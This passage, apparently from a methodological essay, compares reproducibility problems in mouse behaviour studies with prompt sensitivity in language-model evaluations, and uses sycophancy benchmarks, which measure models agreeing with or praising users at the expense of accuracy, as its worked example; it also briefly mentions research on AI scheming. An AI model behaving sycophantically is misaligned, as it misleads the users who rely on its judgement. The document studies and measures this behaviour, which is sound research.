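| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning, which give an early difference more room to grow. The figure of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30. On the much larger MATH500, the same model's answers diverged for more than 90 per cent of problems under BF16, yet its accuracy barely changed. Rounding is therefore a serious problem for anyone who needs to reproduce a particular reply, but it usually has little effect on an average over hundreds of items.

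Repeated sampling also helps. With 64 runs per problem at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 across six hardware settings was below one point for all four models under BF16. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs where the budget allows, or FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. They did not test models above 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

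FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Newer software is designed to keep the order of the sums fixed instead. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes one such method, from Thinking Machines Lab, that makes replies independent of the batch size but slows matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent. Replies can still differ between types of processor, and the paper proposes a way to remove that difference too. Customers of a commercial service can rarely choose any of these options. For them, the batch size is rather like noise in the colony room, except that there is no obvious reason for it to favour one condition if the conditions run side by side.

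### Lessons from research on animal minds

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare research on language models to early comparative psychology, which relied on anecdotes and misread many of them. Comparative psychologists responded by insisting on reproducible conditions, with animals raised the same way for every laboratory. Millière and Buckner worry that research on language models is repeating the early mistakes, because many striking results concern closed models that outsiders cannot examine.

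The case for openness is right, but animal research also shows that reproducible conditions are not enough. The laboratories in Portland, Edmonton and Albany matched their conditions, even using the same sandpaper, and still got different results with the knockout mice. If every group adopted one standard prompt, their scores would agree more closely, but nobody would learn whether the conclusion depended on that prompt.

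Voudouris and colleagues come closer to this point when they advise researchers to vary test conditions systematically. They want to avoid both overlooking an ability that the test hides and crediting a model with an ability it lacks. Their example of the second error is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. One well-chosen variation, such as a new way of splitting up digits, may be enough to expose a hidden ability, but estimating how much a result varies across the prompts researchers ordinarily use takes many variations, most of them routine.

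Later work has extended the comparison to AI agents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, repeats errors from the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, though it does not claim that scheming is impossible. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) want researchers to change an agent's surroundings and study its actions as well as its final score. They quote the primatologist Frans de Waal's remark that "variation in outcome is often a matter of methodology". They also cite an experiment by Voelcker and colleagues (2024) in which reinforcement-learning algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task. Those algorithms learn by trial and error and need no prompt, so a change in protocol can affect systems differently even when no prompts are involved.

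### Sensitivity as a trait of the model

Few people care for its own sake how mice respond to Edmonton's tap water, but how a model responds to different wordings matters to its users. They phrase the same request in countless ways, and they should know if a label can reverse the model's moral judgement. An average over prompts can hide this, because a model that scores 50 under every wording has the same average as one that scores 10 under half of them and 90 under the rest. On this view, researchers should report prompt sensitivity as a result instead of treating it as noise.

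*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) includes prompt sensitivity in each model's profile. It compares matched scores under two prompts and reports both the average size of the change and its direction. If the second prompt raises half of the scores by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10, the average size of the change is 10 points, but the average change is zero. Because the study uses only two prompts, it can't separate a model's general sensitivity from its reaction to that particular pair.

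By contrast, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in models, counts prompt sensitivity as one of two "noise channels"; the other is the randomness of the model's responses.

One experiment with enough prompts and trials can estimate both the effect and its sensitivity to the prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* calculates how much the answers to its survey questions vary over repeated runs, over prompts and between models. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) divides the variance in responses into what the user wanted, how the user worded it and leftover noise. It also warns against the common mistake of treating the variance of the average scores under different prompts as the effect of wording alone. That variance also includes leftover noise, equal to the variance of single trials divided by the number of trials per prompt.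 If single trials have a standard deviation of 20 points and each prompt gets four trials, the averages will have a standard deviation of about 10 points even if wording has no effect. A hundred trials per prompt would cut this to about 2.

The effect of question format can be a nuisance in one study and the main finding in another. In the five models for which Hung had complete data, preferences that a model kept across formats accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance, and the interaction of model, format and outcome accounted for 18.6 per cent. Hung divides the interaction by the sum of the two and gets 0.876. A researcher asking whether a model prefers shutdown to loss of memory should therefore regard most of the apparent preference under any one format as a product of that format, while one studying how models react to formats can treat the 18.6 per cent as the result. Hung's scaling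 removed overall differences between models and between formats beforehand, so the figures don't measure those differences.

A sensitivity score also depends on which part of the prompt was varied. A model that ignores punctuation may still respond strongly to a change of role, so researchers should report what they varied along with the score. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which examines personality tests given to models, divides the variation in responses among five components of the prompt. One is the persona that the model should express. The other four should make no difference, and the paper reports how much of the explained variation comes from them. This method requires researchers to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant to the trait. If they wrongly treat a part as irrelevant, they will count a real change of task as measurement error.

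## Whether deliberate variation makes animal results replicate

Laboratories seldom find out why their results differ, so they can't remove the causes. Some researchers propose deliberately varying conditions within each experiment, so that it includes some of the variation found between laboratories. Several teams have tested this on mice since 2009. In most of the tests involving more than one laboratory, it made little or no difference to how well results replicated.

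### Würbel's argument against strict standardisation

In *Why standardisation threatens reproducibility*, the animal welfare researcher Hanno Würbel argues that strict standardisation makes results harder to replicate. How an animal responds to a treatment depends on its genes and its past and present surroundings. A laboratory can keep its conditions constant, but its staff and the microbes in its animals still differ from those anywhere else. Equally careful experiments in two laboratories therefore give precise answers for different conditions. Würbel calls the attempt to improve reproducibility through standardisation the standardisation fallacy. He developed the argument with S. Helene Richter and Joseph Garner, who also worked on the first tests of it.

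If a drug made mice run 10 metres further in the morning but only 2 in the afternoon, a laboratory that always tested in the morning would report 10 metres, and one that always tested in the afternoon would report 2. If both laboratories tested half of their mice at each time, each would report about 6.

Testing at both times of day works here because the time of day changes the effect of the drug, not just how far mice run in general. It would not resolve the disagreement if the two laboratories differed because one building was noisier.

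Würbel also claims that results from different laboratories grow more distinct as standardisation gets stricter. This is plausible when each laboratory fixes a condition at a different value, but if all of them fix it at the same value, their results should become more alike.

A blogger known as DrugMonkey objected that varied samples improve generalisation, not reproducibility. Würbel accepted that his results depend on better generalisation, but replied that no two studies have exactly the same conditions, so a result has to generalise at least a little to be reproducible. This is a good answer for replications in another laboratory, but a weaker one when a laboratory repeats its own experiment, because far less changes between the two attempts.

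### The case for standardisation, and Crabbe's position

*Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, an article on the microbes in laboratory mice, says scientists began to standardise because they wanted to avoid confounding factors, use fewer animals and make results from different institutes easier to compare.

Researchers can vary conditions without confounding their results if they plan the variation carefully. If most of the treated mice are older than the untreated ones, age may explain the result. Using equal numbers of treated and untreated mice at each age prevents this problem.

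Reducing variation can save many animals, because the number an experiment needs is proportional to the variance of their scores. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number to a quarter. *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability* describes this as the conventional view, and warns that reducing variation within studies may increase variation between them. Planned variation reduces power less than it might seem to, because the analyst knows which mice were older and can subtract the average difference between ages. Any difference in the treatment effect between ages remains, and a researcher who wants a general result needs to know about it.

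Comparability is the strongest of the three reasons, because it supports harmonisation. Würbel considers harmonisation futile beyond a certain point, since some differences are unavoidable. But laboratories can match a good deal, and how much of the disagreement that removes is an empirical question.

Crabbe, who helped run the three-laboratory study of 1998, thinks that standardising the test can improve reproducibility but doesn't solve every problem. He gives three warnings, which apply even when the laboratories agree perfectly. If every laboratory uses the same conditions, they will all miss any gene whose effect isn't visible under them. Researchers may also waste time on effects that occur only under the standard conditions. And they may underestimate how much genes matter, because genes often act by changing how an animal responds to its surroundings.

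### From one promising test to six laboratories

Richter, Garner and Würbel began in 2009 by reanalysing behavioural data that several laboratories had already collected on inbred mice. According to a later paper, *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, the reanalysis suggested that standardisation produces more spurious results and that systematic variation reduces them. Critics objected that the analysis was retrospective and that varying conditions might be impractical.

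The team responded in 2010 with a planned test. In four replicate experiments, it compared standardised groups of mice with groups in which it varied just two factors. The varied groups gave almost perfectly reproducible results. Two factors were enough because they covered the range of differences among those four experiments, but real laboratories may differ in many more ways.

The next experiment, reported in full in the same article, therefore took place in six laboratories, in Giessen, Münster, Munich, Mannheim, Zürich and Utrecht. Each laboratory received 64 female mice, half from the strain C57BL/6NCrl and half from DBA/2NCrl, and compared the strains in five behavioural tests. Each kept all conditions the same for half of its mice, which were tested at 12 weeks old and had only nesting material in their cages. The other half were tested at either 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a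 shelter or climbing structures. Each of the four combinations of age and cage contents had one cage of four mice per strain.

The laboratories shared a supplier, an order of tests and a housing plan, but otherwise followed their own practices. They differed in whether they used white or red light and whether they tested mice in their active or inactive phase. The deliberate variation in age and cage equipment had to represent all these differences.

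The researchers measured disagreement with an F-ratio, which compares how much the strain difference varies between laboratories with how much mice vary within them. A ratio of 1 means the laboratories disagree no more than expected by chance. The ratio averaged 6.3 in the standardised design and 4.8 in the varied one across the 29 measures in the published table. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for cage position in the rack (p = 0.076).

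Even this small gain is ambiguous, because mice of mixed ages differ more among themselves, which lowers the F-ratio whether or not the laboratories' results have become more similar. Many of the 29 measures also overlap, such as the time a mouse spent near an object and the distance it moved there, so they provide fewer than 29 independent pieces of evidence. In both designs, 24 of the 29 measures showed a significant interaction between strain and laboratory. Some conclusions still reversed between laboratories in the varied design. For example, DBA/2NCrl mice explored a new object for longer than the other strain in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich.

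The researchers concluded that their two factors, age and cage equipment, had been too weak. They had chosen these partly because both were known to affect many kinds of behaviour, but the mice had lived with the equipment for only three weeks before testing. The researchers suggested that changes during the test itself, such as to its timing, noise or lighting, might have a more immediate effect.

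### Simulated experiments in several laboratories

The surest way to include the differences between laboratories is to use several laboratories. In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Bernhard Voelkl, Würbel and two colleagues estimated how much this would help. They used data from 440 published studies of 13 treatments in animals with stroke, heart attack or breast cancer.

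They started with 50 studies of cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents. On average, cooling reduced the volume of dead brain tissue by 47.8 per cent, which they took as the true effect. They simulated an experiment in one laboratory by picking one of the studies at random and generating scores for 12 treated and 12 untreated animals from that study's averages and spread. They simulated an experiment in several laboratories by picking several studies and dividing the same number of animals among them. They repeated this 100,000 times.

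| Laboratories (24 animals in total) | 95% interval contains the true effect | Experiment misses the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but intervals from a single laboratory did so less than half the time. Using more animals in one laboratory made this worse, because the interval narrowed around that laboratory's own effect.

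In very small experiments, with 12 animals in total, dividing the animals among three laboratories raised the share of missed effects from 30 to 36 per cent. The researchers therefore recommend using several laboratories only when the experiment has enough animals to give a single laboratory at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

Some of the improvement follows from the method. The true effect was the average of the same 50 studies that supplied the data, so an estimate that draws on more of them will tend to be closer to it. The intervals also became wider, which makes them more likely to contain any given value, though wider intervals reflect the experimenter's uncertainty more fairly. The simulation is useful mainly because it shows how large the gain is and that it occurs for all 13 treatments.

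*Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary on the simulation, emphasises that the biggest gain came from adding a second laboratory. This is expected, because averaging over two laboratories removes half of the variance between laboratories, while a third removes only another sixth of the original amount and a fourth only a twelfth. The commentary also notes that the original studies differed in strain, age and housing. Laboratories that plan an experiment together would probably differ less, so adding one might help less than the simulation suggests.

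### Seven laboratories, three drugs and three stages

The most complete test so far is the open-field study by Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, including Voelkl and Würbel. Seven academic and industrial laboratories in Europe, Israel and the United States tested C57BL/6J mice in three stages about a year apart.

In the first stage, the laboratories agreed on little more than the strain, age, drugs, outcome and length of the test, and each otherwise used its local protocol. The arenas were round or square and white, grey or black, and their lighting ranged from 20 to 350 lux. Mice had from no time to an hour to get used to the room.

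Diazepam, a sedative, could not be used for the comparison because the mice stopped moving altogether. The other drug, MK-801, makes mice more active. At 0.2 milligrams per kilogram, it significantly increased the distance travelled in all seven laboratories. At 0.3 milligrams, the distance also increased in all seven, but the increase was significant in only four. The team had expected a stronger effect at the higher dose and had planned smaller groups for it, so some of the nonsignificant results may be due to having too few mice.

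Overall differences between laboratories accounted for 33 per cent of the variance in this stage, and variation between laboratories in the drug's effect accounted for another 25 per cent. The laboratories agreed that the drug works, but the size of the effect they found varied considerably.

In the second stage, each laboratory tested MK-801 again under its local protocol and under a harmonised one. The harmonised protocol specified nine-week-old female mice, housed three to a cage. Female experimenters wearing gloves picked the mice up by the tail. The mice spent an hour in the room before going into a white arena 28 centimetres square. Suppliers, cage enrichment and tracking equipment still differed between laboratories.

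One group under the harmonised protocol was fully standardised, with 50 lux of light and testing four to eight hours after the lights came on. For the heterogenised group, each laboratory used all four combinations of two light levels (20 or 80 lux) and two testing times (two to four or eight to ten hours after lights-on). The six-laboratory study had recommended trying lighting and time of testing, among other factors.

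| Source of variance in stage 2 | Local protocols | Harmonised, standardised | Harmonised, heterogenised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Drug effect differs by laboratory | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Mice within a laboratory (residual) | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| Total | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.076 |

Harmonisation made the laboratories' results much more similar. The variance in the drug's effect fell from 0.042 to 0.006, and overall differences between laboratories fell by more than two thirds. Heterogenisation did not reduce the variation further. Its figures were slightly higher than the standardised group's, but with only seven laboratories, a difference between 0.006 and 0.011 could easily be chance.

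These variances are safer to compare than the percentages of the total that the paper also reports. The variance between laboratories was more than halved in the heterogenised group, but the total variance also fell, so the laboratories' share dropped only from 38 per cent under local protocols to 31 per cent.

Varying the light and time of testing failed because neither changed the drug's effect or the spread of the scores. Mice in the heterogenised group varied less within laboratories than those in the standardised group. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues suggest that the drug's effect may have been too strong for the time of day to matter. The range of light levels may also have been too narrow. It ran from 20 to 80 lux, while the laboratories' own protocols had gone up to 350 lux, so even a drug effect that depended on bright light would have shown little change.

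The harmonised protocol also gave all the mice in a cage the same treatment, to stop animals agitated by MK-801 from disturbing untreated cage-mates. Under the local protocols, some laboratories had picked mice for treatment at random from within a cage. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this change from that of the others.

The third stage tested whether the harmonised protocol would work with both sexes and with another drug, clozapine, which makes mice less active. One laboratory dropped out because of the pandemic, leaving six. The higher dose (2.5 mg/kg) significantly reduced the distance travelled in all six. The lower dose (1 mg/kg) did so in four, with a trend in the same direction in the other two. Among mice given the higher dose, the variance between laboratories was 1.163 under local protocols and 0.436 under the harmonised one. This comparison covers only treated mice,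 so it shows how much their activity varied between laboratories, not how much the drug's effect varied. The mice's sex made no difference to the results.

The results from repeating the local protocols support part of Würbel's argument. Each laboratory got nearly the same results in the second stage as it had a year earlier in the first, and the stage accounted for almost none of the variance. The differences between laboratories also persisted. We should expect this pattern if each laboratory's results are stable but specific to that laboratory.

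The success of harmonisation fits Crabbe's view better. Harmonisation reduced the disagreement without removing it, and the laboratories came to agree about the drug under only one protocol. An eighth laboratory with a larger or darker arena could still get a different result. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the seven laboratories were unusually interested in data quality, so others might follow a shared protocol less closely.

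### More experimenters and more breeders

Variation has worked better when a laboratory replicates its own experiments. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* reports a benefit from varying the time of testing, the factor that made no difference in the seven-laboratory study. *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population* proposes dividing one experiment into several small ones at different times. According to von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, this made replicate experiments in the same laboratory more consistent, but the benefit does not necessarily extend to other laboratories. A single laboratory can easily vary the date and the batch of animals, which change between its own experiments, but it can't vary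 the building.

Because experimenters can strongly affect results, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues expected them to be a better factor to vary. Laboratories in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück each had four people test two mouse strains. The standardised experiment used 24 mice tested by one person, and the heterogenised experiment used eight mice from each of the other three. Each person tested a full set of mice without knowing which design their results would go into.

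Using three experimenters instead of one did not make the strain differences significantly more consistent across laboratories (p = 0.31). The team repeated the analysis with ten other ways of assigning the experimenters to the designs, and only one showed a significant improvement in consistency. In both designs, C57BL/6J mice reared up on their hind legs less often than DBA/2N mice in one laboratory and more often in another, with no difference in the third.

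The study had only three laboratories and ten outcomes, so it could easily have missed a small benefit, but its breakdown of the variance suggests that any benefit was small. Over the ten outcomes, the laboratory accounted for a median of 25 per cent of the variation and the experimenter for 5 per cent. As a rough guide, averaging over three experimenters would cut the 5 per cent to less than 2 and the combined total from 30 to about 27, so the laboratories would still disagree almost as much as before.

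The 5 per cent attributed to the experimenters may be an overestimate, because each person tested a separate batch of mice at a different time. The figure is far below the 34 per cent in Chesler's tail-withdrawal experiment, which depended more on the experimenter's handling and judgement. Using several experimenters could still help in tests like hers.

In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023) varied where the mice came from. They chose this factor because their group had earlier found lasting differences between mice raised in different animal facilities. Six Swiss laboratories each received one set of male C57BL/6J mice from a single breeding site and another set from five other sites. The same woman tested all the mice with the same equipment, so neither experimenter nor apparatus could account for differences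 between laboratories.

Breeding site explained 4.0 per cent of the variance in 14 measures of weight, behaviour and blood, while the laboratory explained 11.2 per cent. Mixing mice from different breeding sites did not make the groups more varied, since the variance was larger in the mixed group in 45 of 84 comparisons and smaller in the other 39. Differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3 per cent of the variance both with and without mixing.

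Jaric and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because the six breeding sites belonged to only three companies, and commercial breeders may keep their animals in much more similar conditions than research institutes do. However, the interaction between breeding site and laboratory accounted for another 11.4 per cent of the variance, so the mice's origin may have mattered differently at each laboratory. Some of this may be noise, because an interaction between six sites and six laboratories can fit chance differences in many more ways than either factor alone.

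The experiment also had no treatment. It found that mixing breeders didn't make the average weight or behaviour of the mice more similar across laboratories, but it can't show whether mixing them would make laboratories agree about the effect of a treatment such as a drug, which most replications test.

### Insects in three laboratories

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mice, but Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, ran three experiments on insects in Münster, Bielefeld and Jena. The first tested whether hungry sawfly larvae are more active and lie still for less time after a simulated attack. The second tested whether green and brown grasshoppers prefer to sit on patches of their own colour. The third gave flour beetles and their larvae a choice between flour with and without the beetles' antimicrobial secretions.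 All three laboratories followed the same protocols, though they bought or picked some of the insects' food locally.

The replicate experiments reproduced the overall statistical result in 83 per cent of cases but the size of the effect in only 66 per cent. As with MK-801 in mice, laboratories agreed more readily on whether an effect existed than on its size. Each experiment had produced a significant effect in an earlier study, so these rates may not apply to effects that nobody has observed before.

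Mundinger and colleagues recommend using several laboratories or systematic variation, and think that the causes of poor reproducibility in rodent research also apply to insects. Their results are compatible with this, but the experiments had no heterogenised group to compare with the standardised one. They therefore show that insect laboratories can get different results under a shared protocol, but don't show whether deliberate variation would have helped.

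### How much a varied factor has to matter

Varying a factor within an experiment can only remove the disagreement between laboratories that the factor causes. Suppose a treatment's effect differs between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. If the time of testing accounts for 20 of that variance, and every laboratory covers the full range of times, the variance falls to 80. The standard deviation falls only to 8.9 points, an improvement few people would notice. To halve the standard deviation, the varied factors would have to account for 75 of the 100. Researchers should therefore look for factors that change the treatment effect about as much as moving to another laboratory does.

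Age and cage equipment change animals' scores, but varying such factors helps results replicate only if they also change the treatment effect. A small pilot can check this by testing treated and untreated animals at both extremes of a factor. The extremes should be as far apart as those found across the laboratories to which the result should apply. Similarly, an experimenter who varies only the punctuation of a prompt will not account for disagreements between research groups that also use different instructions and scoring rules.

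Varying a factor can be of some use even when the factor turns out to have no effect. The seven laboratories learned, without using extra mice, that MK-801 has much the same effect at 20 and 80 lux and at two times of day. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues regard this as a reason to vary conditions anyway, since the result then applies to a wider range of them.

When no single factor is strong enough, experimenters can use a second laboratory, which changes many factors at once, including those that nobody has identified. This is why von Kortzfleisch and colleagues call the laboratory an "umbrella factor". But the experimenter doesn't control which conditions change and can't tell afterwards which of them mattered. Working with another laboratory also takes a lot of organisation and can raise concerns about intellectual property, so Jaric and colleagues still hope to find an effective way to vary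 conditions within a single laboratory.

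## Deciding what to hold fixed and what to vary

Each condition an experimenter holds fixed limits what the result applies to, but varying it would require more trials and complicate the analysis. The choice therefore depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer. Two researchers testing the same model for the same behaviour can both be right to choose different designs if one wants to know about a single product and the other about the model in general.

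*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. The test used 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. The user asks neutrally whether Luna is the better choice, says "Luna is the better choice, right?", or ends the same sentence with "maybe?" instead. The model may answer only yes or no. If it agrees more often after "right?" than after the neutral question, it is deferring to the user's evident wish for agreement. Each decision also appears with the other option in place of the first, so any preference the model has between the two options cancels out.

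### Four targets

| Target | What the researcher wants to know | What to do with the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | How often does this product flatter its users? | Fix the product's own prompt and vary the users' messages |
| Ordinary use | How much does the model flatter people on average? | Sample the prompts that people ordinarily write |
| Best performance | Can any prompt get the model to judge independently? | Search for the best prompt, then test it on new items |
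| Worst behaviour | How badly does the model flatter within a stated range of prompts? | Test the whole range and report the worst result |

A company that runs an advice service with a settled system prompt should test that prompt with the model version and harness it uses. An average over other system prompts would describe services the company doesn't offer. But customers write their own messages, so the test still has to vary those. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions, one neutral and seven with an added cue, usually from the user. Pleas for reassurance often made the models side with the user more than the neutral version did. A company that tests only neutral messages may therefore underestimate how often its service flatters people.

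To estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use, a researcher needs an average over prompts, which *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends as standard practice for developers presenting a new model. That average depends on which prompts count as ordinary and how common each one is. Parikh worded the question in three ways: whether Luna is the better choice, the same question with both names listed, and whether the user should go with Luna. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 and 17.0 percentage points respectively, as most models agreed less often with the hint than without it. The plain average is a drop of 8.5 points. If half of all users asked whether they should go with something, and the rest were split evenly between the other two wordings, the average drop would be 10.6 points. A researcher who reports either figure should say what mix of prompts it represents.

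A model may be able to judge independently even if it usually doesn't. Lin warns that a model may fail to use an ability under particular test conditions, so one poor score is weak evidence that the ability is missing. In a small check by Huang and colleagues, telling models to judge independently reduced their agreement with users' unsupported statements by about 20 points. It had much less effect, about 4 points, on how often the models sided with people an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

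The best score from a search over prompts is partly luck. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. *State of What Art?* therefore advises developers who choose the best prompt for an application to confirm the choice on new samples.

A claim about a model's worst behaviour needs to state the range of prompts tested, because another prompt could always produce something worse. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models factual questions with a user's opinion framed in 21 ways. The most damaging framing presented a wrong answer as an opinion that user and model shared ("We think the answer is X"). It lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28 per cent. The next worst, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert, lowered it by 16 points,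 so without the shared-opinion framing the study would have reported a worst case little more than half as bad.

Some benchmarks merge two of these targets into one number. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, multiplies a model's best score by one minus the gap between its best and average scores. A model with a best score of 0.80 and an average of 0.60 gets 0.64, the same as a model that scores 0.64 under every prompt. The first model is better for a developer who can pick the prompt, and the second is better for one whose users write their own, so reporting the best and average scores separately is more useful.

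### When one protocol is enough

The case for a fixed prompt is clearest when studying a single known deployment. A fixed prompt also suits a regression test, in which a developer checks whether a new version of a model behaves differently from the last. Both versions get the same prompts, so a main effect of wording cancels out when they are compared.

The developer still has to know how much the score changes between two runs on the same model. When Parikh repeated part of the test on 91 models, the effect of "right?" changed by 4 points on average, so a 4-point difference between two versions would be unremarkable. The prompt must also leave room for the score to change. With both options listed, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes to only 2 per cent of the neutral questions, so adding "right?" could hardly lower that. When the user instead asked whether to go with an option, adding "right?" lowered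 the same model's agreement from 59 per cent to 8 per cent.

A fixed test can also stop working if developers train models on similar requests. Parikh warns that such a model might seem fixed when tested with "right?" but still give way to a tentative user. He suggests changing the construction with each release and keeping the rest of the design. Developers can still compare results with earlier versions if they also run the old prompts.

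Researchers who trace a behaviour to a mechanism inside a model also need tightly matched prompts. They compare the network's internal activity on two inputs, and if the inputs differ in length or layout as well as in the cue, any of these could explain a difference in activity. Parikh's "right?" and "maybe?" sentences would suit this purpose because they differ by only one word. A second experiment would be needed to test whether the same mechanism operates under other prompts.

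Parikh used one fixed wording to find out when in training a difference arises. In four open training pipelines, the models showed no clear preference for "maybe?" over "right?" before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards, all four agreed more with the tentative user, by 10 to 28 points. However, the early models received the question as plain text ending in "Answer:", while the later ones received it as a chat message. This change of format may account for some of the difference.

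### Fix, vary or study

For other questions, the researcher can list every facet of the protocol that a competent colleague might have handled differently, from the system prompt to the scoring, and then ask whether the conclusion is meant to hold when each one varies.

If the conclusion does not need to hold across a facet, the researcher fixes the facet and states its value in the conclusion. If the conclusion should hold across the facet but the individual levels are of no interest, the researcher varies it at random. If the researcher wants to know the facet's effect, or suspects that it changes the effect under study, the researcher treats it as a factor and runs enough trials at each level for a comparison. The table applies these rules to flattery in ordinary use.

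| Facet | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fix | The claim is about this model |
| Decision the user faces | Vary | The result should cover more than cat names |
| Option the user favours | Vary, in equal numbers | The model may prefer one option |
| System prompt | Vary | People reach the model through different products |
| Phrasing of the question | Vary | Users phrase the same question differently |
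| User's confidence | Study | It may change how far the model gives way |
| Reply format | Fix, then check | The scoring depends on it |

These decisions depend on the target. The company with the advice service would fix the system prompt, while a researcher looking for the model's best performance would search over system prompts. Parikh used no system prompt, so the results for the 106 models may not hold for products that have one.

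A feature that is held fixed can still distort the result, so the reply format needs a check. Parikh replaced yes and no with the letters A and B, and swapped their meanings in half the trials. Of 49 models that had clearly resisted "right?", 48 still did. But the apparent sycophancy of some older models largely vanished. MythoMax's agreement after "right?" had risen by 32 points with yes and no but rose by only 4 with the letters, so much of the original effect was probably a habit of saying yes.

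Experiments should usually also vary whether the user is right, because a model improves its answer when it adopts a correct one from the user but gives in to the user when it adopts a wrong one. Seo and colleagues therefore test correct and incorrect opinions separately, and record whether the model was right before it heard the opinion. Without an answer key, researchers can label the claims themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that labels each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that the grader can tell when agreement is appropriate.

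A factor needs several wordings at each level, or its effect can't be separated from the effect of one particular sentence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses two for each, such as "I think the answer is X" and "I believe the answer is X". Huang and colleagues tested two paraphrases of three of their cues on two sets of items. The average effect kept its direction in five of the six comparisons, all except emotional pressure on one set, where the effect was close to zero under both the original and new wordings.

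The levels of a factor should also differ only in that factor. Lin gives the example of a study that compares cultures by prompting in Chinese for one and English for the other, which confounds culture with language. Similarly, adding a sentence about the user's distress also makes the prompt longer. A neutral sentence of similar length in the other condition would control for length.

### Whether two prompts pose the same task

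Random variation only makes sense among equivalent prompts. By Messing's rule, equivalent prompts have the same task or rubric, item content, answer format, level of reasoning and mode of scoring, and differ only in word choice and sentence structure.

Parikh's three wordings share an answer format, reasoning level and scoring method, but they don't satisfy the whole rule. Listing both names adds content to the item. Asking whether to go with Luna changes the task, because a model can approve of Luna in one conversation and Willow in another, but it can't consistently call each the better choice. The models' answers to the neutral question fit this reading. They said yes 48 per cent of the time to the original wording, 31 per cent when both names were listed and 71 per cent when the user asked whether to go with one. Parikh was right to treat wording as a factor and report the three results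 separately.

To apply the rule, a researcher can write the answer key or scoring guide for each version independently. If the same reply would be right under one version and wrong under the other, the versions pose different tasks. For questions without a key, the researcher can give both versions to a few people and see whether their answers change.

The researcher should make this judgement before seeing the models' scores. Dropping variants because their scores disagree with the rest makes a model look more stable than it is. An odd score is a good reason to reread a prompt, but the researcher should exclude the prompt only if it breaks the rule, and should report the exclusion.

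### Reasoning, personas and broken parsers

Messing's rule excludes chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for step-by-step reasoning. *MEQA* (2025), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives its top mark for prompt diversity to those with 50 or more varied prompts per task, and it counts chain-of-thought prompts towards that total. Including them makes sense when searching for the best performance, but it makes an average depend on how many of the prompts ask for reasoning. If a model solves 50 per cent of problems without the request and 70 per cent with it, the average over 50 prompts is 54 per cent when ten of them include the request and 60 per cent when twenty-five do. A researcher who treats reasoning as a factor can report the 50 and 70 per cent separately.

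A persona changes the task if it bears on the behaviour under test. In a test of flattery, telling the model to be a flatterer changes the task, while telling it that it works for a travel agency probably doesn't, though the researcher should check. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used the first kind of instruction to validate a questionnaire, and reports that models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three parts of the scale. This is good evidence that the scale responds to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how sycophantic the models are by default. More generally, Lin notes that a prompt which specifies the task too strongly may measure how well the model follows instructions instead of its own disposition.

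It is harder to decide whether to fix or vary persona instructions such as "be warm and supportive". Companies may well use them, so they belong in a study of ordinary use, but they also encourage the behaviour that the study measures. The researcher should run the experiment with and without the instruction to be warm, and report both results.

Changing the format can also break the parser, the program that extracts the answer from the reply. This changes what the test measures, as the seam on the rotarod did. Researchers can usually find the fault by counting the unreadable replies under each variant, then fix the parser and rescore the stored replies. Discarding the unreadable replies is riskier because the questions that produced them may be harder or easier than the rest.

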